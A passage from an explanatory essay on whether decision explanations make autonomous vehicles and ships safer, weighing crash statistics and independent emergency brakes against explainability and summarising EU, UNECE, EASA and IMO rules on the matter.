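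Crash statistics provide evidence from real traffic. If a fleet drives n kilometres without a certain kind of crash, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. If human drivers have that kind of crash once every 10 million kilometres, the fleet has to cover 30 million kilometres without one to show that it does better. A thousand cars each driving 200 kilometres a day would cover that distance in 150 days, and the result would hold regardless of what the network had learned.

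An independent emergency brake adds protection against faults that nobody has found. If it prevents 95 of every 100 collisions that the planner would have caused, five still happen. In the earlier example, the supervisor with good explanations missed 24 of every 100 failures. The brake also reacts in a fraction of a second, and boredom does not affect its performance.

Finally, the argument that explanations make supervision safer does not apply to vehicles with no supervisor on board. Robotaxis already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and an explanation displayed to a passenger in the back seat cannot prevent a crash.

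This is a strong case, but each part has a limit. A vehicle with restricted operating conditions has to recognise when it has left them, which can be difficult when fog is gathering or roadworks have altered a mapped street. An emergency brake that uses the same camera as the planner may miss the same cyclist. Statistical evidence about the worst outcomes accumulates slowly. If human drivers have a fatal crash once every 100 million kilometres, the same thousand cars would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one, which would take about four years, to show that they are at least as safe. A major software update in that time would cast doubt on whether the earlier distance still counts. Other road users, whom Eriksson describes as people enrolled in a continuously extended laboratory, also bear the risk while the figures accumulate.

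The comparison with driving examiners is incomplete because people already know what kinds of mistakes other people make. Most drivers can guess that someone will misjudge a gap in the rain or fail to see a motorcycle, but few would guess that a network might treat a green gleam on a building as permission to go.

The conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that no other measure would prevent the same failures at least as well. That premise is doubtful for a slow shuttle with an independent brake and a long record of safe driving. It is more plausible for a car with a Level 2 system, whose manufacturer relies on the driver to correct the car's mistakes. The manufacturer has already accepted that safety depends on the driver, so it should have to show that drivers catch the failures. If drivers catch them in trials without explanations, a requirement to add explanations would be hard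 to justify.

The case against explanations is weaker when the explanations are for engineers. Engineers can learn from crash statistics that a fleet hits cyclists too often, but not which fault to repair.

### What the rules require

European rules for cars mostly demand evidence of safe behaviour. Regulation 2022/1426, which Eriksson analyses, is the EU's first framework for approving automated driving systems. It limits the conditions in which a system may operate and relies on scenario tests of the whole system, followed by road testing and surveillance after the cars go on sale. Because the assessment doesn't depend on examining how particular components work, an opaque network can pass it.

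The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-standards forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), this is Regulation 185, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

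Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. They must also have a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. The forum adopted a parallel technical regulation, and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. The summary does not mention explanations of individual decisions. A manufacturer could use such explanations as evidence in its safety case, but could presumably also make the case without them.

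Aviation guidance goes further. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning treats explanations for pilots and other users during operation separately from explanations for developers and investigators. This matches the evidence better than a single demand for "explainable AI" would, because a pilot has much less time to use an explanation than an investigator does. The agency began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025.

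The most explicit demand for explanations is in the rules for ships. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *MASS Code*, a safety code for ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction. The code is not mandatory, applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Paragraph 10.4 of the code calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" throughout its use, including in how it reaches each decision.

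The rest of the paragraph is less demanding than that wording, which sounds like a requirement to explain every manoeuvre. Its stated purpose is for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates. It mentions auditable methods, data sources and documentation as the means. A manufacturer might argue that a good manual and a well-documented training procedure are enough. The paragraph also contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

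Other parts of the code are closer to what a supervisor needs. Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene, wherever that person is. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override them, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness. Ships should also store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions where applicable.

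National authorities will have to decide what counts as ample time and sufficient information. They could ask manufacturers to run experiments like the one with 34 navigators, but with planted faults and a second task. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before adopting a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. That leaves several years to find out which displays help officers catch a ship's errors.
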